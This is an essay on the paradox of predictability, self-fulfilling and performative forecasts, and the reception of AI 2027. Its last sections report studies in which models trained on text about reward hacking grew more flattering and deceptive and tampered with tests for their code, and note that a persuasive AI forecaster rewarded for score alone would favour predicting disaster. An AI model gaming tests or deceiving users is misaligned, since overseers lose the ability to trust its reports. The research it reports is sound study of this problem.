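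Knowing that this chooser always defies the predictor helps us less when he has more options. If there are many, Scriven argued, knowing that he will choose "anything except A" tells us very little. If there are two, a bystander who knows the prediction can name the choice, unless the chooser wants to defeat the bystander as well. He can't always defeat both, because he can be sure of defeating only one fewer predictor than he has options.

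### Who can calculate more?

Scriven's second step assumes that the chooser can finish copying the prediction in time. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson attacked this assumption in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointing out that the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other side does.

Suppose the predictor must do more steps than the chooser to foresee his choice, and the chooser must do more steps than the predictor to copy its prediction. Then they can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. A chooser with two million steps can defy a predictor with one million, but a predictor with three million can foresee that chooser's choice. Every predictor has some chooser who can defy it, and every chooser has some predictor who can foresee his choice. Scriven needed a single chooser who can defy all predictors,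 but his argument doesn't provide one.

Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser who can delay deciding for as long as he likes. If the predictor had the same freedom, neither would ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

In *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971), I. J. Good, who had earlier defined the ultraintelligent machine, tied a person's freedom to their ability to compute faster than whoever is predicting them. On this view, you might be free relative to your neighbour but not relative to a fast machine. You could lose some freedom when somebody bought a faster one, even if you hadn't changed.

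Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that speed is beside the point if the predictor has to reveal its prediction at a fixed time before the choice. However fast it is, the chooser then has time to read the prediction and do the opposite. Write P for the prediction and A for the action, each of which is 0 or 1. The predictor needs P = A, but the chooser makes sure that A = not-P. Together these give

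P = not-P,

which has no solution. Someone watching from outside the universe would have no such difficulty. They could say that the predictor will write 0 and the chooser will then pick 1. The predictor may know this too, but it can't write 1 without making 1 the wrong answer.

When an action depends on a prediction P, the predictor has to solve an equation of the form P = f(P), where f describes the reaction to the prediction. Astronomers can ignore this when they predict Jupiter's position, because their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit.

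Ismael agrees that extra computing power can't help a predictor that must show its prediction to the box. She also argues that no predictor inside the universe could have all the information it needs, because something too far away for any signal from it to have reached the predictor may still affect the box before the light comes on. Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the result is strictly a proof that a perfect predictor and a working box can't meet in this way, not a paradox. He cites two philosophers, Garrett and Joaquin, who think this impossibility needs no further explanation, though he would prefer one.

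Victor Gijsbers instead traces the paradox to the halting problem. According to Takács in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers argues that even a predictor outside the universe will fail if it uses a procedure that the chooser can also run. Rummens (2022) replied in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that this is technically correct but relies on artificial conditions, and that in other cases of the paradox nothing is undecidable.

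Ismael and Gijsbers both seem to be right about their own examples. Ismael's box reacts to an announced prediction, so a predictor can defeat it by not announcing one. Gijsbers's chooser works out the prediction for himself, so withholding it doesn't help.

### Does defying a prediction make anyone free?

The box falsifies every prediction it receives, but nobody thinks it has free will. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that being unpredictable isn't enough for freedom. It isn't necessary either. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you can help just as freely as if nobody had predicted it. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) similarly objects that the physicist Donald MacKay confused freedom with unpredictability when he argued that your choice is open because you could falsify any prediction of it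 that you believed.

These criticisms also apply to Good, because a faster computer doesn't seem like something that could take away your freedom to mend a shed. Even Takács, who thinks the paradox removes an obstacle to free will, accepts that it does little to explain what free will is. Ismael thinks the ability to defy any announced prediction helps explain why people feel free, but she draws no conclusion about free will itself.

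### When the predictor is more capable

The paradox gives people some protection from a much more capable predictor, but only if they learn its prediction. Scott Aaronson makes this point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. She can't tell him the prediction beforehand, but she can prove afterwards that she knew what he would do, for instance by opening a sealed envelope.

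Acting on a prediction usually reveals it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can tell that the insurer expects another crash, and may drive more carefully. Scriven advised saving secret information that predicts an opponent well until there is a lot to gain, because using it puts the opponent on guard. People might therefore learn to resist a capable system that acts on its predictions every day, but this would protect them less from a system that needed to act only once.

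A capable predictor can also exploit people who always defy it. If it wants the box to turn on the red light, it only has to predict green, even though that prediction will be false. Parents sometimes use this trick on small children. Someone who suspects the trick would do better to ignore the prediction or, as Scriven suggested, choose at random.

Keeping a forecast secret may not protect it when people are predicting a more capable party, because that party may be able to work out the forecast itself and then act differently. Secrecy fails for the same reason against a program written to defeat a predictor with a deadline, since the program can run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts.

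### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Most people who react to a forecast are not trying to refute it. They sell their shares, stay at home or vote differently because of it. The equation P = f(P) may then have a solution, called a *self-consistent forecast*, which still comes true after people have reacted to it.

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published general conditions under which a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, and Herbert Simon published a similar result about elections. Suppose a forecaster knows what would happen without a public forecast and how people will respond to any forecast. If the response is *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome, at least one public forecast will come true.

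If a forecast is a single probability, and the true risk changes continuously with the published forecast, then at least one forecast will be accurate even after people act on it. Let f(p) be the true risk after someone publishes a risk of p. The true risk can't be lower than the forecast at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 1. Since f is continuous, the forecast and the true risk must be equal for some p from 0 to 1.

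Suppose an accident has a 60 per cent risk if people believe there is no danger, and that they take more precautions the higher the published risk. The true risk is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a risk of p, people take precautions that change the actual risk to 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.6 will be wrong, because people's precautions will cut the risk to 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 will also be wrong, because people will take fewer precautions and the risk will be 0.45. The only forecast that is still correct after people act on it is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

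The forecaster could also find this number by trial and error, each time publishing the risk observed after the previous forecast. The forecasts would run 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, getting closer to 0.4 because each error is half the size of the last. If people reacted more strongly, so that the risk was 0.95 − 1.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.38. But a forecaster who started at 0.4 would go on to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.3125, getting further from 0.38 each time.

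Suppose a government acts only if the published risk is at least 0.3. If it acts, the true risk is 0.1, and otherwise it is 0.6. Any forecast below 0.3 is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk is 0.6. Any forecast of 0.3 or more is too high, because the government acts and the risk is 0.1, so no single number can be correct. The forecaster can still publish a conditional forecast that is correct whatever the government does, namely that the risk is 0.1 if it acts and 0.6 if it doesn't.

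The theorem applies better to a crowd than to a single ruler, because a self-consistent forecast exists again when many people with different thresholds make the decision. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in proportion to the share of people who act. For a forecast p between 0.2 and 0.4, the risk is then 1.1 − 2.5p, so a forecast of about 0.31 comes true.

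Even a crowd can react suddenly, though. Scriven pointed out that voters' reaction to an election forecast may jump at 50 per cent, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote, but 5 per cent of voters would desert her if a forecast showed her winning. She then gets 47 per cent if she is forecast to win and 52 per cent if she is forecast to lose, so no forecast is right. If only 1 per cent would desert her, a forecast of 51 per cent would come true.

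Scriven also thought Simon's method worked only because the pollster knows two things that voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. A single rich voter who bought his own poll might learn enough to upset the result, at least if he could move enough votes.

There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. If a respected analyst says a bank is safe, its customers may leave their money there, and the bank will survive. If she says it will fail, they may all withdraw their money, and it will fail. Either forecast would be accurate, so she can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish.

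### Stable and optimal forecasts

Companies meet the same problem when they use a statistical model to make decisions. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank may charge more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied models that change the data they are used to predict. They distinguished two goals for a forecaster. A *stable* model is the best model for the data that result from using it. An *optimal* model has the lowest average loss when each model is measured on the data that result from its own use.

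The accident forecast shows the difference. Scoring only the accident itself, the expected Brier score of a forecast p, when the true risk is r, is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The stable forecast is 0.4, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. The forecaster can do slightly better by publishing 0.425, which lowers the true risk to 0.3875. The forecast is then a little wrong, but the accident is also a little less uncertain, and the score improves to about 0.239. The Brier score therefore rewards slightly overstating the risk in this case, although it rewards honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the event.

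The exaggeration is much larger with the government that acts at 0.3. No stable forecast exists, but publishing exactly 0.3 gives the best expected score, 0.13. The government then acts and the true risk is 0.1, so the forecast overstates the final risk threefold.

In both examples, the better score comes with a lower risk of an accident, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose people are so suggestible that an event always becomes exactly as likely as the forecast says, so that every forecast is calibrated. Forecasting an even chance of disaster would then score 0.25, while forecasting certain disaster would score a perfect 0. A forecaster rewarded only for its score would prefer certain disaster to an even chance of it, and would be indifferent between certain disaster and certain safety. This is a reason to be careful about rewarding a very persuasive AI forecaster for accuracy alone.

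Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable model if the model affects the data weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. They also proved that the stable and optimal models are close together under such conditions. In the accident example, they are only 0.025 apart. Neither result implies that a stable model is good for the people it affects. For example, a bank's stable model could accurately predict defaults that the bank's own interest rates helped cause.

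### What *AI 2027* was for

The AI Futures Project hoped people would react to its scenario *AI 2027*. It said it was trying to predict accurately and wasn't recommending any course of action, but it also wanted to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer towards a good future. It wrote one ending in which the race to build superintelligence continues and another in which the race slows, and it invited others to write alternatives.

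In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might carry on.

His answer shows why a warning's effect is hard to predict. A story about a dangerous race between two countries can persuade a government to slow down, or convince it that its rival won't slow down. Simon's theorem assumes that the forecaster knows how people will react, and nobody knew that here.

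The scenario's effect is also hard to measure. Progress in 2025 was slower than it predicted, which could be because the scenario was wrong or because people heeded it. I know of no evidence that it slowed AI development that year. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had already given companies a more direct reason for caution.

### When AI systems read the forecast

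Language models learn from text that includes forecasts about AI. A model trained on many predictions that AI systems will deceive people might learn that AI systems behave this way, which could help make the predictions come true.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They created one set of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that said it never did this. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally tampered with the tests for their own code. Ordinary further training removed the most serious behaviour, such as the tampering, but some milder effects could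 remain.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such actions from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

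These experiments show that descriptions of AI can affect how a model behaves. They don't show how much real forecasts have affected commercial models, which are far larger and go through much more training afterwards. The researchers also added large amounts of artificial text, whereas real forecasts are a very small part of a model's training data.

If the effect is real outside the laboratory, forecasting misbehaviour increases it, which is the opposite of what happens with the accident forecast. Suppose a system would misbehave in 10 per cent of cases if the published forecast were zero, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to that rate. If the forecast is p, the true rate is 0.1 + 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the rate it produces, is then 20 per cent, twice the rate under a forecast of zero.

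But developers read forecasts too. They can remove predictions of misbehaviour from the training text, add accounts of systems that behave well, or test for the predicted behaviour. If their response outweighs the forecast's effect on the model, publishing the forecast will make it less likely to come true.
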